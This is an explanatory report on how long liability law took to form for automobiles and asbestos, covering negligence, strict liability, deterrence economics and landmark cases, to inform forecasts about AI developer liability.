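# How fast liability law formed for past technologies, and what that predicts for AI

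## How liability law forms and how its speed is measured

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Most people can guess who is liable in a familiar case, such as when a driver runs a red light and dents another car. When a technology is new, nobody can be sure who is liable until lawsuits, appeals and statutes settle the question, which takes years or decades. How long this took for earlier technologies may help predict when the prospect of paying for injuries will change how artificial intelligence (AI) developers build and release their systems.

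The date matters because some writers want to rely on liability until legislatures regulate AI developers. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that tort law, the rules under which injured people sue those who injured them, could partly fill the gap. They concede that it may develop too slowly to give developers well-judged incentives. Tort law would be a useful stopgap if it took five years to develop, but if it took forty, the systems that caused the first injuries would be long out of use.

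### From an injury to a rule

An injured person who sues needs a legal ground. The usual one is negligence, or failure to take reasonable care, as when a shopkeeper leaves ice on the step and a customer breaks a leg. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Courts reserve it mainly for especially dangerous activities, so a firm that blasts rock pays for a neighbour's cracked wall even if it laid the charge carefully.

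Product liability, the rules under which makers and sellers are liable for injuries from defective products, mixes strict liability and negligence. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey 2024) gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. This is a manufacturing defect, and the maker must pay even if it ran the factory with all reasonable care. A design defect is in the blueprint, so every unit has it. For design defects, most American courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, which is close to a negligence inquiry. They also apply a reasonableness test when a maker failed to warn of a danger that users could not easily see.

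A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the injured person (the plaintiff) sets out what happened and why the defendant owes money. The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the law gives no right to payment even if every fact in the complaint is true. For a new technology, this stage can matter more than the trial because the judge must decide whether the law recognizes that kind of claim. If the judge denies the motion, the two sides exchange evidence and may go to trial. A jury's verdict binds only the parties, but the loser can appeal, and an opinion from a state's highest court binds that state's lower courts.

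Few claims travel the whole distance. The great majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, and a settlement creates no precedent. Those that do not settle can take several years, or even decades, to reach a final judgment. Judges also end many cases themselves. Ranney (2022), in *Exploring the Fault Lines*, surveyed tort decisions by the supreme courts of five states at ten-year intervals and found that judges had consistently taken more than half of the cases away from juries, either by deciding them before a verdict or by overturning the verdict. (The survey covers only disputes that reached a state supreme court, so the share among all suits could be quite different.)

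American courts have special procedures for cases in which a mass-market product injures thousands of people. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same grievance. For example, a few customers might sue a bank on behalf of a million who were each charged an unlawful $10 fee, which is too little for any of them to hire a lawyer alone. Multidistrict litigation keeps the suits separate but brings those in federal court before one judge for the stages before trial. If four thousand cooks sue in federal courts across the country over the same pressure cooker, one judge supervises the gathering of evidence about its lid. That judge may then hold bellwether trials, which are test trials of a few of the suits, used to estimate what the rest are worth. If the first few juries each award a burned cook about $500,000, both sides can use that figure to negotiate the remaining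 claims.

A ruling in one state does not bind the courts of another. The United States has fifty closely related bodies of tort law, and a new rule spreads, sometimes slowly, as courts copy one another. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court let an injured driver sue a carmaker even though he had not bought the car directly from it. According to Ranney, no other state supreme court relied on that decision to abolish the direct-purchase requirement until 1927. Restatements, which are treatises summarising the law in a field, can speed up the copying, but courts are free to ignore them. The 1965 Restatement endorsed strict liability for defective products. Its 1998 successor calls for plaintiffs in design cases to show a reasonable alternative design. This test is demanding, and Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted it.

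Legislatures can create, change or remove a right to sue at any stage. Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, including the right to sue. If Congress fixed the spacing of ladder rungs and barred states from adding requirements, someone who fell could no longer argue under state law that closer rungs would have been safer. Immunity is protection from liability that would otherwise apply. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a restaurant owner defamed in an online review can sue the reviewer but generally not the website.

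### How liability changes conduct

In the standard economic account, a company takes a precaution when the precaution costs less than the expected payment it avoids, which is the amount owed multiplied by the probability of owing it. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives an example that can be read in millions of dollars. An accident would cost its victims 100, and its probability is 15% with no care. Spending 3 on care lowers the probability to 10%, and spending 6 lowers it to 8%.

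Under strict liability, spending the first 3 on care saves the company 5 in expected payments, so it is worthwhile. Spending another 3 saves only 2, so the company stops at moderate care. This is also the best level for society, because the company now bears every cost of the activity. The table shows the company's total cost, care plus expected payments, at each level of care. The last three columns show Shavell's figures reworked for a company that escapes half of the claims against it, one that pays ten years late, and one that has only 40 in assets.

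| Care | Cost of care | Accident risk | Full, prompt payment | Half of claims escaped | Payment ten years late | Assets of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | **7.5** | **6.9** | **6** |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | **13** | 8 | 7.6 | 7 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 14 | 10 | 9.7 | 9.2 |

In each of the last three columns the cheapest choice is no care at all.

Companies escape claims for several reasons. Victims may not know who injured them. If a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, for example, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Victims may also find a lawsuit too expensive, or be unable to prove causation. Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that courts traditionally require a probability above 50% that the defendant caused the loss, and that a company that expects always to fall below that threshold has no motive to reduce the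 risk. In principle, courts can make up for missing suits by awarding higher damages in those that succeed. If victims sue half the time over losses of $10,000, damages of $20,000 restore the incentive to reduce risk. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that damages above the actual loss ordinarily make sense only where the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

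Raising damages adds no deterrence once they exceed the injurer's assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000, who treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. The same holds for large firms when an accident could cause losses greater than their assets. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it cannot lose more than it has.

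Delay weakens the incentive to take care because a company can invest the money until it has to pay. The table assumes that the company can earn 8% a year, so a dollar due in ten years costs it about 46 cents today. The saving of 5 from moderate care shrinks to 2.3, less than the 3 that the care costs. Courts sometimes add interest to an award, which offsets part of this effect. Delay also compounds with the chance that no one sues. An 80% chance of suit alone reduces the saving to 4, and a five-year wait alone reduces it to 3.4, so in either case the company would still spend the 3. Together they reduce the saving to 2.7, and the company spends nothing on care.

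A negligence rule is more robust in this respect. If courts treat moderate care as reasonable care, a company that spends 3 on care is not liable and avoids the whole expected payment of 15. It would prefer to take no care only if the chance of suit fell below one in five or its assets fell below 20. But this assumes that the company knows what courts will count as reasonable and that courts measure its care correctly, and neither assumption is safe with a new technology.

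### The milestones

This report compares technologies as different as cars and social media using seven dates for each. A lag is the number of years between any two of those dates.

| Milestone | What counts | What makes the date uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment date | The year the technology came into wide public or industrial use | Use spreads gradually, so several years may qualify |
| First documented harm | The first injury that someone tied to the technology in a surviving record | Slow diseases appear long after exposure |
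| First suit | The first known complaint seeking payment for such an injury | Early suits often left no published opinion |
| Threshold ruling | The first influential court decision that lets injured people sue the maker of the technology | Influence becomes visible only later |
| Material payout | A judgment or settlement of at least 1% of the defendant's annual revenue | Parties may keep the sum secret |
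| Settled law | A rule that courts apply widely enough for lawyers and insurers to predict how an ordinary case will end | Predictability is a matter of degree |
| Constraint | A change in design, release or spending that a company makes because it expects courts to hold it liable | Regulation and reputation often push the same way |

The 1% line is a convention. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, it is $500 million, which its directors will notice. Deciding which rulings count as threshold rulings takes more judgment. According to Ranney, the first law review article to describe *MacPherson* as a watershed appeared in 1929, thirteen years after the decision. Minnesota's supreme court had already removed the same barrier to suing negligent manufacturers in 1892.

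Liability can constrain companies decades before the law is settled, because uncertainty itself can make a company careful. Shavell varies the earlier example so that high care costs 5 and reduces the risk to 9%, and supposes that courts applying a negligence rule make mistakes. They rate moderate care as no care a third of the time, but high care as no care only 5% of the time. Moderate care then costs the company 6.3, including the payments it can expect to owe because of these mistakes, while high care costs 5.45, so the company takes more care than the law requires. Defensive medicine, in which physicians order unnecessary tests to protect themselves against lawsuits, fits the same logic. But if courts are likely enough to overrate a company's care, Shavell says, the company will take too little.

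Not every constraint makes a product safer. A company may avoid studying a risk because it fears that its research will later be used as evidence against it. Shavell describes this problem for drug makers, and van der Merwe and colleagues raise the same concern about AI developers.

Liability law can also become predictable before it changes how companies behave. Even when lawyers can predict the outcome of every ordinary case, companies may carry on as before because few victims sue or the sums are too small to matter. Insurance can also weaken the law's effect on behaviour. Shavell notes that when an insurer cannot observe how well a utility trains its plant operators, coverage reduces the utility's motive to train them. Law can settle in the defendant's favour too, as when a broad immunity makes outcomes predictable without constraining the defendants it protects.

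The starting year of a lag needs as much scrutiny as the end year, and a lag is hard to interpret without knowing both the starting year and why it was chosen. In Ranney's chronology, which is partly taken from the historian James Flink, experimental motor vehicles appeared in the 1890s and remained a luxury until about 1910, and it took until 1930 for most Americans to have owned one. *MacPherson* came 21 years after 1895, six years after 1910, and 14 years before 1930. All three starting years are plausible, and the best one depends on what the lag is for. For a forecast about AI, the natural choice is the point at which enough people use a technology for injuries to reach the courts in numbers.

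### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to serve as the starting point for a forecast. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, observed that planners tend to focus on the details of their own project and neglect how long similar projects took, which makes them too optimistic. They recommended an "external approach", now better known as the outside view, in which the forecaster finds the typical outcome in the class and then adjusts for the case at hand, adjusting less where such judgments have predicted poorly. If an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, books of its kind average 4,000, and the correlation between the editor's predictions and actual sales is about 0.6, the corrected estimate is 8,800. Kahneman recalled in McKinsey Quarterly that he was working on a project when a colleague, asked about comparable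 teams, estimated that 40% had failed and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Choosing the class is hard because a broad one supplies more cases but mixes unlike things, while a narrow one may not include the outcome that eventually occurs. Kahneman's later advice, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), was to try more than one class and think harder if they disagree. Technologies that have been through the courts make a small class, and some of them are censored cases, in which the awaited event has not yet happened and only a minimum lag is known. Leaving those cases out makes the law look faster than it has been.

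## Automobile liability, from drivers to manufacturers

When a car injures someone, the driver, the manufacturer, or both may be at fault. American courts held careless drivers liable almost as soon as there were cars, using rules they had made for wagons and trains. Carmakers had a defence that drivers lacked, and courts took about half a century to remove it.

Both 1896 and 1908 are plausible starting years for the histories of driver and manufacturer liability. In 1896 the Duryea brothers sold thirteen cars of a single design, the first American cars built in series. That May, one of them hit a cyclist in New York and broke her leg, often cited as the country's first car injury. Ford brought out the Model T in 1908, when 255 American companies were making cars (Pearl 2020, *Hands Off the Wheel*). By 1912 motor vehicles outnumbered horse-drawn carriages in New York. The better deployment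 date is 1908 because it is closer to the start of wide public use.

### Drivers

A driver who hit a pedestrian in 1903 faced the same legal test as a man driving a wagon, which was whether he had taken reasonable care. According to Ranney, lawmakers had little trouble fitting cars into the existing law of the road, because nineteenth-century jurists had expected road traffic to change. Statutes that required trains to obey speed limits and sound whistles were a model for the other rules. Connecticut set the first state speed limits for cars in 1901, and nearly every state had basic rules of the road within fifteen years.

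The case law then grew very fast. In 1905 a four-page article could summarise every American decision on car accidents, but by 1936 the same job would "call for an encyclopedia", according to Richard Nixon, then a law student at Duke, whom Sellwood (2017) quotes in *The Road to Autonomy*. Nixon complained that courts were still applying rules from the days of the horse and buggy and stretching them when they disliked the result. Sellwood concludes that technology had outpaced the law. This seems too harsh for suits against drivers. Between 1920 and 1930, registered cars rose from 8.1 million to 23 million and annual deaths from 12,500 to 32,900, so the courts had many more collisions to decide. With thousands of decisions applying a familiar rule, the outcome of the next case became easier to predict.

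The law was unsettled for decades on who besides the driver had to pay, and to whom. If a teenager with no money hit someone while driving his father's car, the victim wanted to sue the father. From about 1912 some courts allowed this by treating any family outing as the owner's business, but nearly half the states rejected the idea. Many legislatures barred passengers from suing a friend who had given them a lift, and many courts returned to an ordinary duty of care toward passengers only from the late 1950s. Nearly all states refused to class cars as dangerous instrumentalities, which would have made drivers almost strictly liable.

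Accident victims could recover little by suing a driver who had no money. Gifford (2018) reports in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions* that only 27% of the cars registered in 1929 had liability insurance. A Columbia University committee studied accident victims and found that 79% of those with permanent disabilities received nothing when the driver was uninsured, compared with 4% when the driver was insured. Massachusetts made insurance compulsory from 1927. Other states preferred weaker laws that let owners show they could pay out of their own pockets, and 29 jurisdictions had such laws by 1935. Compulsory insurance spread much more slowly, reaching 22 states by 1975 and 45 by 1997.

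In 1932 the Columbia committee proposed to drop fault. Under a no-fault system, insurance covers a victim's medical bills and lost wages up to a limit, whoever caused the crash, and in return the victim has less right to sue. States had quickly made the same bargain for factory injuries, with 43 passing workers' compensation laws between 1911 and 1921. But Ranney points out that employers, unlike car owners, could pass the cost on to their customers. A New York bill based on the plan failed in 1938, and no other state legislature took it up. Massachusetts adopted the first American no-fault law in 1971, 39 years after the proposal, and 16 states had one by 1975. No state has joined since 1976 and several have repealed their laws, partly because no-fault insurance was more expensive than its supporters had promised.

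By then insurers were settling ordinary claims by formula anyway. In a 1970 study summarised by Gifford, H. Laurence Ross found that most claimants with provable losses recovered something even where the case for fault was weak. Adjusters often valued a claim at three times the medical bills, so a victim with $2,000 in hospital charges could expect about $6,000. The law for drivers was settled in the sense that the outcome of ordinary claims was predictable.

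### Whether drivers respond to liability

As these insurance laws spread, economists could test whether liability changes how people drive. An uninsured driver with savings has a financial reason to be careful that an insured driver lacks. But both also want to stay alive, so the effect of liability could be too small to notice.

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used data from all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998 to measure how no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability, affected traffic deaths. Most states that adopted no-fault made insurance compulsory at the same time, and earlier studies had measured the two changes together. Cohen and Dehejia compared no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance alone, and estimated that limiting drivers' liability raised traffic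 deaths by about 6%. In states that kept ordinary lawsuits, they estimated that compulsory insurance cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points from a base of 12.9%, and that each point of that reduction raised deaths by about 2%.

The second estimate is less reliable than the first. It lost statistical significance when the analysis was limited to the four years around each new law, and the overall effect of compulsory insurance on deaths was unclear. Past studies of no-fault also disagree. William Landes found in 1982 that it increased deaths, but two researchers who repeated the analysis with more years of data found the opposite, and two other teams found no significant effect. *On the Road Again*, a later study of American states from 1982 to 2006, provides some support, as it found higher death rates where states had raised the minimum amount of insurance. Together,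 the studies suggest that drivers respond to liability, probably by a few per cent.

### The privity rule and *MacPherson*

The carmakers' defence was privity, the rule that only someone who had bought a product directly from its maker could sue the maker for carelessness. The rule goes back to *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an English case of 1842. Wright had a contract with the Postmaster-General to supply a mail coach and keep it in repair. The coach broke down and injured its driver, Winterbottom, who sued Wright and lost because they had no contract with each other. Lord Abinger, one of the judges, foresaw "the most absurd and outrageous consequences" if Winterbottom won, because any passenger or passer-by could then sue over an overturned coach.

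American courts applied the rule to machinery. In 1888, a Missouri man named Heizer was feeding grain into a farmer's new threshing machine when its cylinder flew apart and killed him (Drake 2010, *The Tort Revolution*). In 1892, the state's supreme court rejected the suit over his death because the manufacturer had sold the machine to the farmer, not to Heizer. Car buyers faced the same obstacle because their contracts were with dealers rather than carmakers.

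Exceptions to the privity rule had been accumulating for decades. In 1852 New York's highest court let a woman sue a drug maker that had put belladonna, a poison, in a jar labelled dandelion extract, even though she had got it through a pharmacist. Courts went on to exempt food, lamp oils and scaffolding, usually reasoning that these were inherently dangerous. By 1909 the New York court had stretched the category to include a seltzer siphon and a coffee urn that had exploded.

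In 1911, Donald MacPherson was driving his Buick when a wheel's wooden spokes crumbled and the wheel collapsed, throwing him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, and there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the bad wood and that Buick had not made one. In 1916, Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.*, upheld MacPherson's claim. Buick admitted owing a duty only to the dealer, who Cardozo observed was the one person almost certain not to drive the car. He reasoned that a manufacturer must build a product carefully, whatever the contracts say, if carelessness is reasonably certain to make the product dangerous to life and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again.

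Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented. He thought a car was not dangerous by nature, unlike siphons and urns, which work under pressure. His position had judicial support in 1916. A federal appeals court in New York had rejected a very similar claim over a Cadillac wheel the year before, and it did not reverse itself until 1919.

### From negligence to strict liability

*MacPherson* gave drivers the right to sue manufacturers, but they still had to prove that the company had been careless, which is hard when the evidence is inside a factory or was destroyed in the crash. In 1944 Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court proposed dropping that requirement, in an opinion that no other justice joined. The case was *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.*, in which a bottle had exploded in a waitress's hand. Traynor argued that consumers could no longer judge how well mass-produced goods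 were made, and that the manufacturer was better placed to prevent injuries and could insure against their cost and spread it over all its customers.

The first major break came with *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960). Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth for his wife Helen in May 1955. Ten days later she heard a loud noise from under the hood, the steering wheel spun in her hands, and the car hit a brick wall. The car was too badly damaged for anyone to find the cause. The purchase contract limited the manufacturer's obligation to replacing defective parts. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to enforce that clause, noting that all the big carmakers used the same one and that buyers could not bargain over it. The court held Chrysler, the manufacturer, to an implied promise that the car was fit to drive, and ruled that the promise covered Helen even though she had not bought the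 car.

A promise is a matter of contract law, so victims who relied on one had to meet contract law's requirements, such as notifying the seller promptly. California removed those requirements in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman was using a home workshop tool as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and hit his forehead. Traynor, now writing for a unanimous court, held that a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort if it sells a product knowing that buyers will not inspect it, and a defect then injures someone. The manufacturer's liability no longer depended on notice or contract terms. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, put the rule into section 402A of its Restatement of Torts.

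Scholars dispute why this took until the 1960s. Drake credits professors and judges, and thinks students who learned progressive legal theory in the 1920s put it into practice when they became judges thirty or forty years later. Graham's *Strict Products Liability at 50* describes several other accounts, including one that gives more credit to injured people and their lawyers. If Drake is right, the delay was roughly the length of a legal career, and more lawsuits in the 1930s would not have shortened it much.

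### How the rules spread

Other states were slow to copy *MacPherson*. In 1960, 44 years after the decision, William Prosser, the leading American torts scholar of the period, wrote that it had "swept the country". Massachusetts had followed it in 1946, but Mississippi did not until 1966. Even in New York, some intermediate courts hindered the new rule while others helped it along, as Van Detta (2026) recounts in *Two Steps Forward One Step Back*.

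Strict liability spread about twice as fast. Missouri, where Heizer's family had lost, adopted it in 1969, and by the mid-1980s at least 46 states had it or an equivalent. The speed is partly an illusion, though, because the early cases mostly concerned manufacturing defects. When lawyers turned to design defects in the 1970s, courts drifted back toward asking whether the design had been reasonable.

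The political scientists Canon and Baum (1981), in *Patterns of Adoption of Tort Law Innovations*, traced 23 new tort doctrines through the state courts between 1876 and 1975. They concluded that doctrines spread very differently from statutes, largely because courts depend on litigants. A legislature can copy a neighbouring state's seat-belt law in its next session, but a supreme court can't adopt a neighbour's product liability ruling until a suitable victim has sued and appealed. Graham (2012) adds in *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles* that victims and lawyers may bring very few lawsuits when they are unsure whether they have a claim.

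Researchers disagree about whether states copy their neighbours. Canon and Baum found little regional pattern in the order of adoption. *Ecology and Culture in the Communication of Precedent among State Supreme Courts* disputes this, using more than 18,000 citations to other states' decisions in 5,976 opinions from 1870 to 1970. However, a court may cite a neighbour's decisions without adopting its rules. Lutz, in *Regional Leaders in the Diffusion of Tort Innovations among the American States*, studied the adoption of eight doctrines and found regional leaders, some of which were not early adopters.

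*Social Network Analysis and the Diffusion of the Strict Liability Rule* (2012) examined how strict liability for manufacturing defects spread among state courts from 1963 to 1987. It found that courts tended to follow other states in the same federal circuit (states that share a federal appeals court), and that these ties mattered more than economic or political conditions. Courts were also more likely to adopt the rule when either party controlled both the legislature and the governorship.

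### Crashworthiness

The car cases discussed so far all concerned a defect that caused the crash. But many people die from injuries during the crash itself, when the driver hits the steering column or another car comes through the door. Courts did not recognise a manufacturer's duty to limit injury in a crash, called crashworthiness, until sixty years after the Model T.

*Evans v. General Motors* (1966) arose after a car hit a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon from the side and killed its driver. The plaintiff alleged that the frame should have had side rails, as some competitors' frames did. The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the dismissal, reasoning that collisions are not an intended purpose of a car and that manufacturers need not build cars that are safe to crash.

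Two years later, in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), the federal appeals court in St. Louis took the opposite view. A head-on collision had driven the steering column of a Chevrolet Corvair into the driver's head. The court held that carmakers must take reasonable care in design because they know many of their cars will crash, even though nobody buys a car to crash it. The maker is liable only for the injuries that the design adds. If the collision alone would have broken the driver's leg, and a badly designed column also fractured the skull, the maker pays only for the skull fracture.

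The Chicago court abandoned *Evans* in 1977. Mississippi's supreme court, which had also been late to give up privity, accepted crashworthiness claims in 1985.

### Whether liability made cars safer

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966, five months after *Evans*. The Act let a federal agency set design standards for every new car. The first standards, which applied to cars built from January 1968, required seat belts and steering columns that give way in a crash. *Larsen* came in March 1968, so federal law obliged General Motors to fit a safer column before any appeals court had held that the company could be liable for not fitting one.

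This timing suggests that the Act did more than liability did to bring in crash protection. The death figures are harder to interpret. Dividing the deaths in Ranney's table by the number of registered cars gives the following rates.

| Year | Registered cars (millions) | Deaths | Deaths per 10,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 8.1 | 12,500 | 15.4 |
| 1930 | 23.0 | 32,900 | 14.3 |
| 1940 | 27.5 | 34,500 | 12.6 |
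| 1950 | 40.3 | 34,700 | 8.6 |
| 1960 | 61.7 | 38,100 | 6.2 |
| 1970 | 89.2 | 54,600 | 6.1 |

The death rate fell by half between 1940 and 1960, before *Greenman*, *Larsen* or any federal standard. Plausible causes include divided highways, better tyres and driver education, none of which depended on lawsuits against carmakers. The rate then barely moved in the 1960s, just as strict liability was spreading. This is weak evidence against liability or the Act, because most cars on the road in 1970 were older than the first standards. By 2010 deaths had fallen to about 35,000 despite many more cars and miles, but carmakers faced both federal standards and lawsuits throughout those forty years, so it is hard to separate their effects.

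Comparing states worked for drivers but works badly for manufacturers, because a carmaker sells the same model in all fifty states. A strict rule in California may make cars safer in North Carolina too, and the comparison would show no effect. One early study, which Rabin discusses in *Impact Analysis and Tort Law*, compared spending on product liability insurance in states with strict liability and states with negligence rules. That spending reflects what companies feared they would have to pay, but it is weak evidence of how they built their products.

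It is also hard to tell whether individual verdicts changed what manufacturers did. In February 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford over a Pinto whose fuel tank had caught fire after a rear-end collision. In May the federal safety agency made an initial finding that the tanks were defective, and in June Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars, so the verdict may have had little to do with the recall. The award was about 0.3% of Ford's annual revenue of about $40 billion, well short of a material payout, and the judge cut it to $3.5 million.

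Liability may still have pushed manufacturers beyond the federal minimum, because the Act allowed suits under state law even when a car met federal standards. The Supreme Court narrowed this rule in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), barring a suit over a missing airbag because the federal standard had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. The Act probably contributed more than liability to the crash protection of the late 1960s, but nobody has reliably measured how much liability added.

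### The lags

| Event | Year | Years from 1896 | Years from 1908 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drivers** | | | |
| First compulsory insurance law in force | 1927 | 31 | 19 |
| Majority of states with financial responsibility laws | 1935 | 39 | 27 |
| First American no-fault law | 1971 | 75 | 63 |
| **Manufacturers** | | | |
| Threshold ruling (*MacPherson*) | 1916 | 20 | 8 |
| Implied promise of safety to drivers (*Henningsen*) | 1960 | 64 | 52 |
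| Strict liability in tort (*Greenman*) | 1963 | 67 | 55 |
| Mississippi abandons privity | 1966 | 70 | 58 |
| Crashworthiness (*Larsen*) | 1968 | 72 | 60 |
| Strict liability in nearly all states | about 1985 | 89 | 77 |

The table has no threshold ruling for drivers because their liability never required one. For manufacturers, the choice of starting year greatly changes the wait for *MacPherson* but has little effect on the wait for anything later. The first constraint on a carmaker may date from the Pinto recall of 1978, 70 years after the Model T, though earlier, less publicized design changes may have gone unrecorded.

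## Asbestos liability, from first diagnoses to bankruptcy

Asbestos, a fibrous mineral that does not burn, usually makes people ill decades after they breathe its dust. Manufacturers had used it widely for about seventy years before an American appeals court upheld a verdict against them in a sick insulation worker's lawsuit. The lawsuits that followed bankrupted the largest producer within nine years.

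### Early diagnoses and the first suits

Companies were selling asbestos packings, roofing felt and paper by 1880, but consumption was minimal before 1900 and grew quickly afterwards. Virta (2006), in *Worldwide Asbestos Supply and Consumption Trends from 1900 through 2003*, puts American consumption at 20,400 tonnes in 1900 and 153,000 in 1920. The best deployment date is therefore 1900. Starting from 1880 would add twenty years to every lag.

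In 1906 a London physician, Montague Murray, told a government committee about an asbestos factory worker who had died in 1900 with badly scarred lungs. In 1924 another British doctor described the same disease, asbestosis, in a patient who had woven asbestos cloth for twenty years. Two government inspectors, Merewether and Price, then examined 363 textile workers and reported in 1930 that about a quarter of them had asbestosis. Britain issued dust regulations for asbestos factories the next year.

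In the United States, the first official compensation claim for asbestos disease dates from 1927. Around 1930, employees of Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, began to sue the company. In 1933 it settled eleven of these suits for about $30,000 in total, and the workers' lawyer promised to bring no more. Because these suits were settled, they set no precedent for later victims to use.

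### What held the law back

Asbestosis generally appears ten to twenty-five years or more after the first exposure. Mesothelioma, a deadly cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, takes similarly long to appear, and asbestos is its only established cause. The delay misled researchers as well as workers. A 1945 survey of insulation workers in navy shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of the men had done the work for less than ten years, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the appeals decision that eventually opened the courts to such workers. In 1964 the New York physician Irving Selikoff began publishing studies that included men with much longer careers. He and his colleagues found signs of asbestosis in almost half of the 1,522 insulators they examined. Over 90% of those with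 more than forty years' experience had abnormalities.

Under workers' compensation laws, employees give up the right to sue their employer in return for no-fault payments. Many early versions covered accidents but not diseases, which allowed the suits of around 1930. As states added lung diseases, people who worked in asbestos factories lost the right to bring such suits. An insulator employed by a building contractor could still sue the manufacturer, but only where courts had abandoned the privity rule. Texas adopted strict liability for defective products in 1967, two years before Borel sued there.

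Time limits also blocked claims. Most states require an injured person to sue within a year or two, and many courts at first counted from the date of exposure. A man who breathed asbestos in a shipyard in 1943 and fell ill in 1968 would have lost his claim by 1945, when he still felt well. Legislatures and courts later counted from when the victim knew, or should have known, of the injury.

*Asbestos Litigation* (2005), a report from the research institute RAND by Stephen Carroll, Deborah Hensler and colleagues, is the fullest account of the lawsuits. It describes evidence that several major manufacturers knew of the dangers of asbestos by the 1930s and concealed them from their employees. When lawyers for insulators produced this evidence, the companies replied that it concerned factory workers. The lawyers then had to look for proof that the companies also knew of the danger to insulators.

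Even victims who overcame these obstacles could rarely identify whose asbestos had injured them. An insulator might handle a dozen brands at fifty building sites, and every exposure adds to the damage. If courts required strict proof of whose product caused the harm, each manufacturer could blame the others and all of them would escape liability.

### *Borel*

Clarence Borel began insulating pipes and boilers in 1936 and worked mostly in Texas. He testified that he blew dust out of his nostrils by the handful at the end of the day, and that he and his fellow workers believed the dust dissolved in the lungs. Doctors diagnosed him with asbestosis in early 1969. He settled a compensation claim that July and sued eleven manufacturers in October. He died of mesothelioma before the trial, and his widow took over the suit. The jury set the damages at $79,436.

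The manufacturers argued on appeal that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulators until about 1968. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, disagreed and held every manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert, which meant keeping up with the science and testing its products. An expert witness had counted "dozens and dozens" of articles on asbestos and health from before 1935, and none of the defendants had ever tested the effect of its products on insulators. The ruling made concealment less of an obstacle because a plaintiff could use old medical journals to show what a company should have known, without having to find out what its executives did know.

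The court also held that manufacturers had to warn the workers themselves and could not leave this to the contractors who bought the insulation. Starting in 1964, Johns-Manville printed a caution on its packages advising users to avoid breathing the dust. The court called that advice "black humor" because insulators had no way to follow it.

The Fifth Circuit relied on a 1952 Texas case to decide who had caused Borel's disease. In that case, two companies' pipelines had broken at about the same time and spilled oil and salt water into a landowner's lake. Nobody could divide the damage between them, so the Texas court let the landowner collect all of it from either company. The Fifth Circuit treated the asbestos makers the same way. Borel had used all their products and each exposure could have added to his injury, so each company was liable for the whole sum unless it could show which part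 it had caused. Four defendants had already settled for $20,902, and the other six jointly owed the remaining $58,534. The court also rejected the argument that Borel had sued too late, because he had not known of his disease until 1969.

The court acknowledged that strict liability for a failure to warn is close to negligence, but the distinction still decided this case. The jury had found Borel careless of his own safety, which under Texas law at the time defeated a negligence claim but not a strict liability claim.

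*Borel* is the threshold ruling for asbestos, but it did not settle the law. In 1981 a Texas trial judge tried to save time by treating *Borel* as proof, in later suits, that asbestos insulation was unreasonably dangerous. The Fifth Circuit rejected this in *Hardy v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation* (1982) because the *Borel* jury's verdict left too much unclear, so plaintiffs still had to prove the danger in each suit. States also disagreed about which defences manufacturers could raise. As late as 1991, California's supreme court ruled that a manufacturer could escape liability for failing to warn by showing that scientists had not known of the risk when it made the product (Los Angeles Times, *Makers of Hazardous Products Get Legal Shield*, 1991).

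### Mass claims

The first lawyers to bring claims after *Borel* took large financial risks, because each claim needed medical experts and a detailed work history. By the mid-1980s, according to RAND, law firms near shipyards and petrochemical plants had cut their costs by filing claims in large groups and negotiating one price for each group. Defendants paid weak claims along with strong ones to save legal costs, and some paid a few hundred dollars to almost anyone who sued. Ordinary claims now had fairly predictable outcomes, but it was still hard to predict how many would be filed.

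Time limits on lawsuits increased the number of claims. Once an X-ray showed scarring, a worker in most states had to sue within a year or two, even if he was not short of breath. He could lose his claim if he waited to see whether he developed cancer, but if he sued at once, he traditionally could not sue again. Many states eventually allowed a second suit for cancer, and some courts let healthy claimants register their claims and wait. But law firms were also arranging mass medical screenings near workplaces, and by the late 1990s more than 90% of new claims were for conditions other than cancer.

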